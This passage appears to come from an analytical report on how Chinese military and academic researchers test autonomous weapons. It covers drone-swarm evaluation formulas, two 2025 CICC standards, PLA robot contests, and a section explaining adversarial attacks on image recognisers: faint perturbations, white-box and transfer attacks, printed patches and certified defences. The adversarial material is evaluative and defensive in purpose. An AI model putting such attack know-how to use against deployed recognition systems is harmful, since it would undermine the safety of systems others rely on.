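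Simulated trials can include a foreign decoy that the PLA has never captured, but its appearance and behaviour would depend on intelligence reports and guesswork. The parts of the simulator that represent the enemy would therefore be the least validated, although they may matter most to the result. Secrecy makes mistakes in the simulator harder to fix, because outsiders who might notice them would not see the model.

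Testers can reduce the danger by validating each important condition separately and stating where the model has never been compared with reality. They can also use simulation to find cases where the weapon barely succeeds, then focus their live trials on those cases and on conditions an enemy could create. In the smoke example, 20 live runs in smoke would produce about 12 errors, whereas the simulator predicted one.

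## Testing drone swarms

A simulator that models one drone accurately can still predict a swarm of a hundred inaccurately, because the drones share information, divide the work and react to each other. The swarm can therefore behave in ways that don't appear when each drone is tested alone.

Suppose nine drones look at a truck and each independently has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a tank. If the swarm attacks only when at least five drones report a tank, it will attack the truck about once in 30,000 encounters. If every drone copies the first one to report, the swarm will attack 5% of the time. If a single report is enough, it will attack 37% of the time. Testing the drones one at a time would show a 5% error rate in all three cases.

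Testers can calculate these figures only because they know the rule and the errors are independent. Nine drones with the same recogniser would often be wrong at the same time. If the drones learned to coordinate through training, there may be no written rule to use in the calculation. Losses multiply the cases further, because a swarm of 100 that has lost ten drones could have any of about 17 trillion combinations of survivors.

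Liang and colleagues at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University regard emergence, the ability of a group to do more than its members can individually, as the main purpose of a swarm. In their 2020 review, they propose that testers examine the network that links the drones, the algorithms that direct them and the capability of the whole group.

### Whether the network survives losses

The network lets one drone use another's sensors or weapons. Enemy fire and jamming will remove some drones from it, and Liang and colleagues propose a way to estimate how well the rest would stay connected. They start with each drone's influence:

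Sᵢ = (k₁dᵢ + k₂eᵢ) / Σⱼ(k₁dⱼ + k₂eⱼ)

Here dᵢ is the number of links that drone i has, and eᵢ is the proportion by which the network's efficiency falls if that drone disappears. Experts choose the weights k₁ and k₂. The influences add up to 1, and their entropy measures how evenly the swarm shares them:

D = −Σᵢ Sᵢ ln Sᵢ

In a simplified example with four drones, a drone's influence depends only on its number of links. If the drones form a ring, each has two links and an influence of ¼, so D = ln 4, or about 1.39. If three of them connect only to the fourth, the hub has an influence of ½ and the others have ⅙ each, so D is about 1.24. The ring has the higher D and is safer, because it can lose any one drone and the other three stay in contact. In the second network, an enemy who destroys the hub isolates every survivor.

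Liang and colleagues then simulated two networks of 100 drones in random positions, linking any two drones within radio range. The networks had entropies of 4.4094 and 4.4863, against a maximum of ln 100, or about 4.605. Networks of about 82 and 89 equally influential drones would have the same entropies. The researchers removed drones from each network, at random or in a deliberate attack, and counted the drones in the largest group still connected. Deliberate attacks broke up both networks much faster than random removal did, but the network with the higher entropy always kept the larger connected group.

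This is a weak test of the formula, because a useless measure would rank two networks correctly half the time. A more basic weakness is that entropy measures only how equal the drones are. A ring of 100 drones scores the maximum of 4.605, yet an enemy can cut it into two groups of 49 by destroying two drones on opposite sides. A hundred drones linked only in isolated pairs also score 4.605, although that network is disconnected before any attack. Testers would need to measure the largest connected group directly and use entropy, at most, as a quick way to compare similar networks.

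The formula also describes only a single moment. Liang and colleagues point out that links in a moving swarm constantly break and form, that swarms are very sensitive to delays, and that small drones have little power for their radios. A tester would have to repeat the calculation throughout a flight and measure delays and power use separately.

### Scoring a search algorithm

Liang and colleagues would judge the algorithms on reliability, portability and explainability as well as the usual software criteria, such as correctness and speed. They want testers to find out when an algorithm works and which inputs defeat it. Their procedure includes choosing indicators for a particular combat task, assembling real and simulated data, running the algorithm in simulation under extreme conditions and finally trying it in an operational test.

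They also offer a single score for an algorithm that sends drones to search for enemy targets. With some of the symbols changed and the drones added up one by one, it is:

E = Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ |pᵢ(t) − gᵢ(t)|² × |pᵢ(0) − gᵢ(t)|² × mt/(TAN) × C/C* dt

The position of drone i at time t is pᵢ(t), and gᵢ(t) is the position of its current target. The search uses m drones, lasts for time T and covers an area A with N targets. C is the total length of the drones' routes, and C* is the shortest possible total. A lower score is better. The score is lower when drones close in on their targets quickly, their routes are near the shortest possible, and the search finishes early with few drones. It is also lower when the area is larger or there are more targets.

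Multiplying all these factors together is an arbitrary choice, and it produces strange results. Suppose one drone flies straight to its target at constant speed v and the search ends when it arrives. If the target is a distance L away and the other factors stay the same, the score is proportional to L⁵/v. A drone whose target is 2 kilometres away scores 32 times worse than one whose target is 1 kilometre away, although both flew perfectly. If a drone's target is at its launch point, the second factor is zero, and the drone adds nothing to the score however far it flies. The number of drones enters the formula twice, so doubling it quadruples the score unless the extra drones shorten the search.

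Liang and colleagues present the formula but no trial results. A buyer would learn more from separate figures for the share of targets found, the time taken and the number of drones lost.

### The capability of the whole group

Liang and colleagues say testers must assess a swarm's capability as a whole, while it changes and while an enemy opposes it. One of their examples is detecting stealth aircraft, which reflect little radar energy back to the transmitter but may scatter more of it elsewhere. Testing one receiver alone would not show how well a swarm detects them, because detection also depends on the number and placement of transmitters and receivers. In earlier work, the team found that good placement could greatly improve detection and that four receivers per transmitter generally worked well.

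They also recommend measuring how much each drone contributes to the swarm. A tester could remove a drone and see how far the swarm's performance falls, but the effects of removing drones individually do not always add up to the effect of removing them together. If two relay drones back each other up, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both splits the swarm in two. To measure emergence, testers could fly the same search with the links between drones switched off and then on. If the separate drones find 60% of the targets and the linked ones find 85%, cooperation accounts for 25 percentage points. The difference might turn negative under jamming, when a false report from one drone can mislead the rest. Liang and colleagues give formulas for the network and the search algorithm, but no general measure of emergence.

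A later proposal shows how hard it is to avoid adding up single drones. In *基于任务可靠性的无人集群作战试验方案设计*, Wang Jingyu and colleagues (2025), mostly from the National University of Defense Technology, design a way to plan operational tests of swarms. They warn against simply summing the effectiveness of individual drones and say that lists of indicators are weak at assessing emergence. But their own model calculates the chance that at least one scout succeeds in a strip of ground from the chances of the individual scouts:

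R = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each scout has a 55% chance of succeeding against an anti-aircraft gun, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 99.97%. This figure is valid only if the scouts' outcomes are independent, which they would not be if a jammer cut off all ten at once. Wang Jingyu and colleagues include a backup communication channel in their model but leave communication between the drones to future work.

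The paper's simulated example has 21 scouts, 39 attack drones and three targets in an area of 16 by 20 kilometres. The selected plan has an average reliability of 99.2%, but according to the paper's table, it sends all 21 scouts to strips that contain an anti-aircraft gun but no targets. The model allows this because it assigns a reliability of 1 to any strip that no scout visits. A field test would immediately reveal this mistake, which can't be seen from the average reliability.

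### Four gaps in 2020

By 2020 China could fly large swarms but had no agreed way to evaluate them. *Review on current status and technology method of unmanned swarm test evaluation* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) lists flights of 67, 119 and 200 fixed-wing drones in 2016 and 2017, and an exercise with 56 unmanned boats in 2018. These were demonstrations of abilities such as launching in quick succession, forming groups and keeping formation.

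Liang and colleagues identified four gaps between China and the United States:

- Theory: Chinese researchers had no theoretical method for testing and evaluating swarms in simulation.
- Standards: work on general standards for cooperation, collective intelligence and combat between intelligent systems had hardly begun.
- Test environment: teams built separate facilities for particular algorithms and uses, which duplicated work and could not represent a mixed battle well.
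- Evaluation method: nobody had proposed a way to evaluate how well a swarm fights through autonomous cooperation.

They credited the US military with a 2011 test framework for autonomous systems and several research programmes, but said it had published no mature results that others could use, so the American lead was mainly in organisation and experience.

In a review submitted in March 2022, Zhao, Yu and colleagues still found unclear indicators, vague standards and outdated methods. They sorted the indicators in earlier studies into perception, analysis, decision and action. Many describe equipment that a single drone could carry, such as radar or cameras, but some apply only to a group. One of these is the number of combat loops, or complete chains from a sensor through a decision-maker to a weapon and its target. If three scouts, two command drones and four attack drones are all linked,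 there are 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 loops against one target. Losing a command drone removes 12 loops, compared with six for an attack drone.

In February 2025, He, Shu and colleagues at the China Aero-Polytechnology Establishment wrote in *Research on the Comprehensive Test Standard for UAV Swarm* that test requirements and methods were still unsettled and that no system of standards existed. They proposed one with 11 groups of technical standards, including one for testing emergence, but the paper gives no procedure for that test.

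### The 2025 evaluation standard

CICC issued two voluntary standards for cooperating unmanned systems on 29 September 2025, and both took effect the same day. The one for scoring a system is CICC's *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems－Effectiveness evaluation* (2025), numbered T/CICC 02007-2025. It covers drones, ground vehicles and boats that work together, and divides their performance into four areas:

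- Situational awareness includes the share of targets detected, the share of threat levels judged correctly and the share of warnings that prove true.
- Decision-making includes how fully the system breaks down a task, how many scheduling conflicts it resolves and how quickly it makes a new plan.
- Planning includes the distance from obstacles, the length of routes and the share of potential collisions avoided.
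- Motion control includes errors in position, the share of faults detected and the time the network takes to recover from an attack.

Most of these metrics are simple ratios that testers can check, which makes them more useful than experts' marks out of 100. But some are incomplete. Warning accuracy, for example, is the number of true warnings divided by all warnings, which ignores missed threats. A system that gives one correct warning and misses nine other threats scores 100%.

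To combine the metrics, experts rank them by importance and the data determine how far apart their weights are. The standard first calculates an entropy weight u for each metric, like Yan and Liu's data weights for single drones. It then compares neighbours in the experts' ranking:

r = u(higher) / u(lower), or 1 if this ratio is below 1

Suppose the experts rank collision avoidance above detection and detection above route length, and the entropy weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The ratios are then 2.5 and 1, so the final weights are 56%, 22% and 22%. The data can make two metrics equal but can't reverse the experts' order. This is a sensible safeguard that Yan and Liu's method lacks, although the weights still depend on which results testers compare.

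The final score runs from 0 to 1 and places the system in one of three grades.

| Grade | Score | Examples of abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Simple intelligence | 0–0.35 | Keep formation and avoid collisions within the group |
| Group cooperation | 0.35–0.75 | Recognise static targets, avoid static obstacles and reorganise after losses |
| Swarm intelligence | 0.75–1.0 | Recognise moving targets, avoid moving obstacles and handle complex emergencies |

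The evaluation standard describes the top grade as a high level of emergence, but the grade depends on a weighted total of separate metrics. Several metrics, such as consistent behaviour and conflict avoidance, measure the group, but none compares it with what its members could do separately. The standard also does not specify how to grade a swarm that scores 0.8 but cannot avoid moving obstacles.

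The grades are not pass marks. For threat assessment, the standard gives 0.8 as an example of the minimum usually set before a system may enter combat. At that rate, a system that judges ten threats independently would get all ten right only about 11% of the time. The standard also gives 0.8 as an example of the minimum for warnings, and 200 milliseconds as an example of the maximum delay in predicting a situation. It requires routes to keep a safe distance from obstacles but lets the user set that distance.

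### The 2025 testing standard

The other standard, CICC's *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems－Verification testing* (T/CICC 02008-2025), sets out how to collect the data. Testing starts in simulation, continues with real hardware connected to the simulator and ends with real vehicles. At each stage the testers prepare and check the equipment, run the scenario, collect and analyse the data and write a report. Reviewers then decide whether the system may move to the next stage, but the standard does not state what the system must achieve to pass.

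In some field tests, testers cover a drone's satellite antenna, disconnect a sensor or order particular drones to leave the network, and time how long the others take to reconnect. They also use portable fans to create wind and jammers to disrupt communications. For threat assessment, they determine the correct answer afterwards from expert judgment or reliable intelligence.

The physical site needs airspace at least 2 kilometres by 2 kilometres and up to 500 metres high, with varied ground, a mock town and a controlled body of water. Tests must cover communication delays from 50 milliseconds to 2 seconds, loss of satellite navigation and failed members of the swarm. They must also include at least three combinations of weather and light: clear weather by day, rain at dusk and fog at night. If a swarm fails only in fog at night, testers who ran just these three combinations could not tell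 whether the fog or the darkness caused the failure.

The CICC testing standard counts 2 to 8 vehicles as small scale, 9 to 20 as medium and more than 20 as very large. He, Shu and colleagues had proposed calling any swarm below 64 drones small and reserving "very large" for more than 512. A test with 25 drones would therefore count as very large under the standard, but its success would be weak evidence about a swarm of 500, because messages, collisions and failures could spread differently in the larger swarm.

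Most of the firm numerical limits in the testing standard concern measurement quality. Testers may lose no more than 1% of the data, and the clocks on different vehicles must agree to within 10 milliseconds. Without synchronised clocks, testers could not tell which drone reacted first. But the standard does not set how many times to repeat a scenario, so testers could fill in the results table from a single successful run.

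The two standards also seem to define one measure differently. After an attack, the evaluation standard divides the number of links among the surviving drones by the number in the whole network. The testing standard divides the number of working links by the largest number theoretically possible. Suppose a swarm of ten drones has 20 links and loses two drones, leaving eight with 14 links. The first method gives 14/20, or 70%. Eight drones could have 28 links, so the second gives 14/28, or 50%. A developer and a buyer using different standards could therefore get different results for the same swarm, even if both applied their standard correctly.

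The two documents partly fill the standards gap that Liang and colleagues described by offering an evaluation method and a specification for a test environment. They do not show that anyone has built that environment or that the PLA uses the method. Both standards list Beijing Institute of Technology and a maker of unmanned helicopters among their drafters, and the testing standard also lists the Chinese Flight Test Establishment and an agricultural company. Neither lists a PLA unit. Both refer to enemies and combat, but the only outside standards they list as required references are two civilian ones for small drones.

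### Learned models as evaluators

Several recent proposals use machine learning to score swarms and other teams that include drones. *Intelligent Assessment Method for MAV/UAV Collaborative Combat Effectiveness* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues of the Air Force Engineering University, 2025) trains a neural network on simulated battles to predict how effectively crewed and uncrewed aircraft fight together. *基于优化XGBoost的无人机集群作战效能评估及分析* (张, 张 and colleagues, 2026) combines many decision trees to assess swarms and uses Shapley values to explain the results. *Intelligent evaluation of the robustness of unmanned swarms in cooperative sensing scenario* (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar approach to examine how well drones continue to sense together under different attacks.

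A trained evaluator can produce a score quickly, so planners could compare many versions of a swarm before flying any of them. But the evaluator learns from the simulator and will repeat its mistakes. It may also give unreliable scores when a swarm behaves differently from the evaluator's training examples, as it does when new behaviour emerges. The evaluator is itself a learned component, so testers would have to validate it against real flights before relying on it.

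*基于GraphRAG的无人机集群作战效能评估* (李, 杨 and colleagues, 2026) says that swarm assessment still lacks a path from simulation to evaluation. It proposes to build one by organising simulation data in a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. One of the four authors works at the Army equipment department's aviation representative office in Beijing, which suggests that people close to military acceptance work are interested in the problem, but does not show that the office has adopted the method.

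## Testing against deliberate deception

The jammers in CICC's swarm tests attack the drones' radio links. An enemy can also change what a drone's camera sees. Some of the writers in Bresnick's sample worried about such altered inputs, which are called adversarial examples. In a well-known demonstration, researchers added a faint pattern to a photograph of a truck, and a neural network identified the truck as an ostrich. *A Review of Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Image Classification* (2022), by Li, Sun and colleagues at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, describes this case and others that worked in the physical world. In 2019, for example, the Chinese company RealAI stuck printed images on a pair of glasses and used them to unlock 19 models of phone that had face recognition.

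### Why a faint pattern can matter

One explanation is that thousands of tiny changes add up. Suppose a simple recogniser multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. A total above 0 means "tank", and a particular picture of a tank scores 1. If someone changes every pixel by 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, and chooses each direction to lower the score, the total falls by:

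10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2

The score is now −1, so the recogniser no longer reports a tank. If the changes go up or down at random, they mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by only √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02. A recogniser can therefore pass a test with random noise and still fail against a deliberate change of the same size.

Li and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about why image-recognition networks can be deceived. Some blame the way networks divide up the space of possible images, and not every simple recogniser of this kind has the weakness.

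### What each score can support

Testers first limit the size of the change, because a large enough one could turn a picture of a tank into a picture of a truck. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the rule is:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The bars stand for a measure of distance, such as the largest change to any one pixel, and ε is the limit on that distance. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the recogniser still gets right when an attacker can make any change within that limit.

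In a white-box test, the attacker knows everything about the network and can calculate which changes to an image will most reduce its accuracy. In a black-box test, the attacker can at most submit images and see the network's outputs. A transfer attack is a black-box test in which the attacker prepares images using a substitute network and then tries them on the real one.

The results below are for an imaginary recogniser and 1,000 images, with the same limit on every change.

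| Test | Images right | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 950 | Accuracy when nobody interferes |
| Random noise | 930 | Resistance to sensor noise of this size |
| Transfer attack | 700 | Resistance to images prepared on these substitutes |
| White-box attack | 120 | Robust accuracy is no higher than 12% |
| Certified bound | 40 | Robust accuracy is no lower than 4% |

The white-box attack found harmful changes for 830 of the 950 images that the recogniser had got right. Another 40 have a certified bound, which is a mathematical proof that no change within the limit will alter the answer. It is not known whether the remaining 80 are safe.

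Enemies seldom have a copy of the network, so Li and his co-authors want more research on black-box tests, including tests that mix deliberate changes with natural noise. But an enemy who recovers a crashed drone may be able to copy its network, and the white-box score is then the relevant one for every other drone with the same software.

### Beihang's results

*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) presents AISafety, an open-source testing platform led by Beihang University. It includes 15 adversarial attacks, 19 kinds of ordinary corruption such as snow and blur, ten defences and 23 measures. The team tested it on standard collections of everyday images, including CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 pixels across, and the larger ImageNet. The table gives the share of images that four networks still got right.

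| Network | Clean | Transfer attack | Black-box attack using queries | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 89.4% | 20.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, best defence | 79.9% | 78.2% | 52.1% | 55.5% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 82.3% | 70.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, trained on adversarial examples | 74.2% | 26.6% | 14.8% | 5.5% |

A buyer who ran only the transfer test on ImageNet would choose the undefended network, which fails completely in the white-box test. Guo and colleagues conclude that transfer attacks can be a poor guide to robustness, especially on large image datasets.

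Another of their measures is misleading in a similar way, because it moves images in random directions and an attacker doesn't choose directions at random. It records how far the images can move before the network's answer changes. The average distance was 35.2 for the undefended ImageNet network and 18.1 for the trained one, so the undefended network appears about twice as robust.

The best defence on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy on clean images by 9.5 percentage points. Under AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks, it kept 50.3% of images right, compared with none for the undefended network. If an enemy alters a share q of the images in this way, the defended network gets more right overall when:

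50.3q > 9.5(1 − q), so q > 16%

The undefended network would make fewer mistakes against an enemy who rarely attempts deception. Defences can also leave networks vulnerable to ordinary image corruption, as Guo and colleagues found with TRADES, a method that worked well against deliberate attacks on small images. A drone defended this way might be harder to deceive but perform worse in snow.

The term "adversarial accuracy" is also risky in a contract. Li and his co-authors define it as the share of altered images that deceive the network, so a high figure is bad. Guo and colleagues define it the same way in their formula for white-box attacks, but in their results they evidently report the share still classified correctly. A requirement for 90% adversarial accuracy could therefore mean that the network resists nine attacks in ten or that nine in ten deceive it.

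### What a failed attack cannot prove

An attack is a search for a harmful change to the input. As with a search for failures in driving scenarios, finding none does not prove that a system is safe. The best-defended CIFAR-10 network classified 55.5% of images correctly under a standard white-box attack, but the same network classified only 52.1% correctly under the black-box attack and 50.3% under AutoAttack.

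A black-box attack can do better than a white-box attack, which has full knowledge of the network. White-box attacks usually follow gradients, which show how the output changes as each pixel changes. Some defences make the gradients useless without making the network more robust, so the attack fails to find harmful changes that still exist. Guo and colleagues recommend black-box tests partly to expose such defences.

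Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) warn in *RobustBench* that evaluation errors often lead researchers to overestimate robustness. They cite a large study in which AutoAttack found more weaknesses in almost every defence than the original tests had. *Evaluating the Evaluators* adds that unverified software and unequal computing budgets can create a false sense of security.

These studies concern mistakes by researchers who wanted to find the weaknesses. An enemy has more reason to look for them and can invent an attack after the weapon enters service. Testing against known attacks is still worthwhile, because a weapon that fails needs no further investigation. But adding more of them gives no statistical guarantee against an unknown attack, because testers can't sample attacks that don't exist yet.

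### What certified methods add and cost

A certified method calculates the range of outputs the network could produce across all permitted changes to an image, rather than searching for an attack. If "tank" scores highest throughout that range, no attack within the permitted limit can succeed, including one that nobody has invented yet.

The exact calculation is NP-complete, so it can take impractically long as the network gets larger. Researchers therefore calculate a cautious approximation, which can fail to certify an image that is safe. According to Li and colleagues, a method called CROWN improved the certified limits by 26% over an earlier method and took about a minute on one processor core for a network of more than 10,000 neurons.

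If each image took a minute, certifying one image for each of the 390,625 combinations in a scenario library with eight parameters would take 271 days on one core. A thousand cores would finish in six and a half hours, so the computing time is manageable for a network of that size. Larger networks take longer, and testers would have to repeat the work after each retraining.

CICC also suggests randomised smoothing in its 2025 reliability standard. The system classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, which allows a statistical guarantee even for large networks. A missile with a fraction of a second to choose its target may not have time to classify that many copies.

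Even a certificate that was easy to compute would leave important gaps. It applies only to the images tested and to changes within ε. A camouflage net or a sticker on a turret changes some pixels completely, so it exceeds that limit. A certificate also shows only that the recogniser's answer stays the same within ε, so the method can certify a wrong answer, such as mistaking a tractor for a tank.

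### Who built the tools

AISafety came from a state laboratory for software development at Beihang. Some of its co-authors are from the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the National Key Laboratory for Complex Systems Simulation. Its project documentation mentions national defence as one field in which AI is widely used, but the project's stated aim is an open-source community, and its planned demonstrations are in image classification, text sentiment analysis and speech recognition. These details don't show that the military uses the platform.

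Yinpeng Dong's team at Tsinghua University presented another platform in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019). The team used the name RealSafe in the paper's slides and ARES (Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Safety) in its code repository. The slides and the repository both list 15 attacks and 16 defences, so the two names probably refer to the same software.

ARES draws two curves for each network, one showing how accuracy falls as the permitted change to an image grows and the other how it falls as the attacker makes more attempts. In one published comparison, the accuracy of two networks fell to zero by 20,000 queries, but one fell more slowly. A single score at 20,000 queries would have hidden this difference, which matters if a weapon can detect or block repeated attempts. The Tsinghua team criticised an earlier platform, DeepSec, for testing defended networks with images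 prepared against undefended ones. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) describes a later version of ARES, which adds seven collections of images that differ from the training data.

RealAI and others later launched a public benchmark based on ARES, according to Li and his co-authors. RealAI also helped write the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's *人工智能安全框架* (2020), an AI security framework prepared under the guidance of the industry ministry's cybersecurity bureau. This work links RealAI to the civilian government, but it does not show that the PLA uses ARES or RealSafe.

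Beijing Institute of Technology lists a similar platform among its research. *CANARY*, by Sun, Chen and colleagues, presents the platform as a way to compare both networks and attacks. Here too, the university's name alone does not establish that the military uses it.

The review by Li and his co-authors has the clearest military connection. Two of them list test and appraisal among their research interests, and a third lists testing and defence acquisition. They compare ten toolkits, including ARES and AISafety, and more than 30 measures. They describe the field as at an early stage, with no agreed measure of robustness. The review shows that people at a PLA university who study weapons testing know the tools, but not that any test base has used them.

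The published scores also come from ordinary photographs, so a thermal or radar recogniser would need its own tests. Language models create another problem, because a limit on pixel changes has no simple equivalent in text. Adding the word "not" to a scout's report can reverse its meaning, so testers would have to judge each change by its effect on meaning, not its size. *AISafetyLab* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), from Tsinghua's Conversational AI group and Beihang, presents a newer toolkit for evaluating and improving AI safety, but it is not specifically military.

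### The robustness tests in CICC's standard

The reliability standard, T/CICC 35012-2025, brings many of these methods together in its chapter on testing.

| Test | What testers do | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial samples | Apply standard attacks within a stated limit, along with changes in brightness, viewing angle or how much is hidden | Robust accuracy, false alarms and missed targets |
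| Transfer attack | Prepare inputs on substitute models and try them on the real system | Share that succeed, and successes per query |
| Boundary attack | Use only the system's answers to look for the smallest harmful change | Number of queries and size of each step |
| Adversarial patch | Show printed or projected patterns to the camera | Success rate by angle, light and distance |
| Sensor deception | Interfere with sensors in simulation or on a closed site | False alarms, missed targets, position errors and protective responses |
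| Distribution shift | Change the data and monitor the system's inputs and outputs | When the alarm and fallback respond |

The patch and sensor tests most closely resemble what an enemy would do to a weapon. The standard requires testers to repeat the patch trial on site, because a pattern that works on a screen may fail on paper or in poor light. It also includes a check on whether combining several sensors helps resist deception. For example, a decoy that looks like a tank to a camera may be cold, which a thermal sensor could detect.

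A separate test uses a quick, one-step attack. This weak attack can miss harmful changes, so its score is an upper limit on robust accuracy. CICC misleadingly describes the test as a way to estimate a basic lower limit on robustness.

The acceptance measure is a bigger weakness. In a clause on training with adversarial examples, CICC recommends using the average over several attacks for final acceptance. Suppose a recogniser gets 90% of images right under one attack, 84% under another and 21% under a third. Its average is 65%, but an enemy who knows the results will use the third attack. The standard also has a formula for the share of images that the system gets right under every attack, which would be a better basis for accepting a weapon. In this example, that share can't exceed 21%.

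None of these clauses sets a pass mark. A buyer would have to specify the attacks, the permitted size of the changes and the required score in the contract, and update the attacks as new ones appear.

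## Competitions run by the PLA as test venues

Two PLA contest series work partly as tests: the Army's 跨越险阻 (Kuayue Xianzu) for ground robots and the Air Force's 无人争锋 (Wuren Zhengfeng) for drone swarms. Organisers must set tasks and scoring rules in advance, as a buyer using CICC's robustness tests would, and then apply them to real machines from many makers on the same ground. Both series produce demonstrations, but neither is a stage of the official test and appraisal process.

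### The Army's ground-robot challenge

The Army's equipment department runs 跨越险阻, which English-language reports call "Crossing Obstacles", "Overcoming Obstacles" or "Conquer Obstacle". According to China Military Online's *PLA Army to host "Crossing Obstacles 2020" land-based unmanned system competition* (2020), the series began in September 2014 and takes place every two years.

The details of the 2016 contest below come from China Daily's *Unmanned ground systems to multitask for Chinese army* (2016) and Shephard Media's *China explores military UGV designs*. Those of the 2018 contest come from *China holds UGV competition with focus on autonomy, mobility* (2018). The 2023 entry comes from a CSET survey of contests the PLA announced in 2023 and 2024.

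| Year | Place and time | Entrants | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | First round in Tahe, Heilongjiang, in September; final in Fangshan, Beijing, in October | 73 teams, of which 22 reached the final | Five groups of vehicles |
| 2018 | Changping, Beijing, 12–23 September | 61 lead organisations and 136 teams | Ten groups in four categories |
| 2020 (plan) | September to October | Open to universities, institutes, companies and individuals | 15 ground events and a separate part for water vehicles |
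| 2023 (announcement) | Not given | Not given | A scenario contest, a concept contest and an algorithm contest |

The PLA called the 2023 edition the fifth, which implies that a fourth took place between 2018 and 2023 and that the series had fallen at least a year behind its two-year schedule. There is no clear public sign of a sixth edition by October 2026.

Private companies made up 26 of the 61 lead organisations competing in 2018, more than any other type. The PLA also competes in its own contest. Popular Science's *China's Army Hosts An Autonomous Robot Contest* lists vehicles from the National University of Defense Technology and a military transport institute among the 2016 finalists. The PLA Military Transportation University won one of the five groups, according to Army Recognition's *Chinese army to organize unmanned ground system challenge Conquer Obstacle 2016*. An approval authority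 would normally want more distance between the people who set a test and the people who take it, though this overlap does not suggest that the judging was unfair.

### What went wrong in 2016

Some entrants in the 2016 final met conditions they had not faced in the first round. In Group E, which tested how well cargo vehicles could cross difficult ground, a stone cut a rear tyre on North Guangwei Technology's vehicle, and the vehicle got stuck in the mud. China Daily reported that team members needed more than half an hour to lift it out, which badly hurt their result. One of the company's engineers said the team had not tried the mud road in the first round and would switch to all-wheel drive.

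In group C, operators searched for hidden dangerous goods with small remote-controlled robots. The organisers wanted to test mobility, searching and resistance to jamming. Zhejiang Supcon Research's robot missed every hidden item because it lost its signal. Liu Lisheng, a researcher at the company, blamed the long distance and obstacles such as concrete and containers, none of which had appeared in the first round. His company mainly built robots that patrol electrical substations, which usually travelled on smooth city roads.

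The main benefit of a contest for testers is unfamiliar ground. Supcon's engineers could have run their robot past the same substation hundreds of times without learning that a row of containers would cut its signal.

But a bad result does not show which part of a machine failed. Even with an excellent target recogniser, the Supcon robot would have found nothing, because the radio failed first. Judges who want to assess a learned component need its recorded inputs and outputs as well as the final score. A contest's label can also be misleading, as in Group C, because a robot that a person steers throughout provides little evidence of autonomy.

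### One swarm task, step by step

The Diplomat's *The PLA's AI Competitions* (2020) describes 无人争锋, which it translates as "Unmanned Dominance", as a challenge to develop drone-swarm technology. It distinguishes the series from the Air Force's other drone contest, 智胜空天 ("Intelligent Aerospace"). A participant's account, *The Third "Unmanned Vanguard" Intelligent Swarm System Challenge*, describes one task and apparently translates the same name differently.

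Each team sends three to five rotary-wing drones into the competition area to look for targets. They may fly in formation and approach from any direction. Fixed-wing drones wait in the air nearby. When the rotary-wing drones find a target, they send its position and an attack order, and a fixed-wing drone drops a simulated munition on it.

The score rises with the accuracy of the reported position, the accuracy of the drop and the speed of the whole task. Measuring the reported position separately helps to show whether an error came from the search or the attack. If the searchers report a target 6 metres east of its true position and the munition lands 6 metres east of the target, the attacking drone hit the position it was given and the error came from the search.

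The account gives no formula for combining accuracy and speed, and the formula could matter a great deal. If teams lost one point for each metre of error and each minute of delay, a team that missed by 2 metres after eight minutes would tie with one that missed by 5 metres after five minutes. If the real munition had a destructive radius of 4 metres, only the first team would have destroyed its target.

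This task requires two kinds of drone to cooperate, so it tests more than formation flying. It is less clear how difficult the targets are to recognise. If they look the same in every edition, teams can train their software on pictures of them, and a high score would not show that their drones could find a camouflaged vehicle.

Some contests do not test target recognition. "Game of Huashan-2023", another PLA contest in CSET's survey, required algorithms to guide a swarm's attacks and interceptions using only real-time data on target positions. This is a reasonable way to compare tactics, but a winning swarm would still need a separate test of whether it could locate targets itself.

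### How judges turn a run into points

Adding up points is the simplest scoring method. *未知空间挑战赛* (2022), the World Robot Conference's rules for a civilian robot contest in a mock abandoned factory, uses this method. In the mobility task, a robot has one attempt and earns points for each obstacle and for its time. It earns nothing for an obstacle if a person intervenes.

These rules clearly penalise human help, but they score each obstacle separately. In a real mission, a robot stuck at the second obstacle never reaches the third. If a robot has an independent 80% chance of passing each of five obstacles, it will earn 80% of the obstacle points on average, but its chance of completing the course without help is only 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

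Sun, Xiong and Chen proposed a more elaborate method in *Evaluation of the Intelligent Behaviors of Unmanned Ground Vehicles Based on Fuzzy-EAHP Scheme* (2014). EAHP extends the analytic hierarchy process, the pairwise comparison method that Yan and Liu used to get expert weights for drones. It lets experts answer with a range, so they can say that staying on the route is two to four times as important as speed instead of having to say exactly three times.

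The "fuzzy" part deals with sharp boundaries between grades. If an error below 50 centimetres were "good" and anything above it "fair", a difference of one centimetre could change a vehicle's grade. Fuzzy scoring lets a result belong partly to both. For each grade j, the judges calculate:

bⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢ × rᵢⱼ

Here wᵢ is the weight of indicator i, and rᵢⱼ is the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the vehicle's result on that indicator belongs to grade j. When the indicators form a hierarchy, the judges do this for each group and then combine the groups in the same way.

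A simplified example has two indicators, average error from the route and time, and three grades, good (100 points), fair (60) and poor (20). An average error of 20 centimetres is fully good and 60 centimetres is fully fair. A time of 10 minutes is fully good, 15 is fully fair and 20 is fully poor. A result between two of these values belongs partly to each of the two grades, in proportion to how close it is to each.

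| Vehicle | Error from route | Points for route | Time | Points for time |
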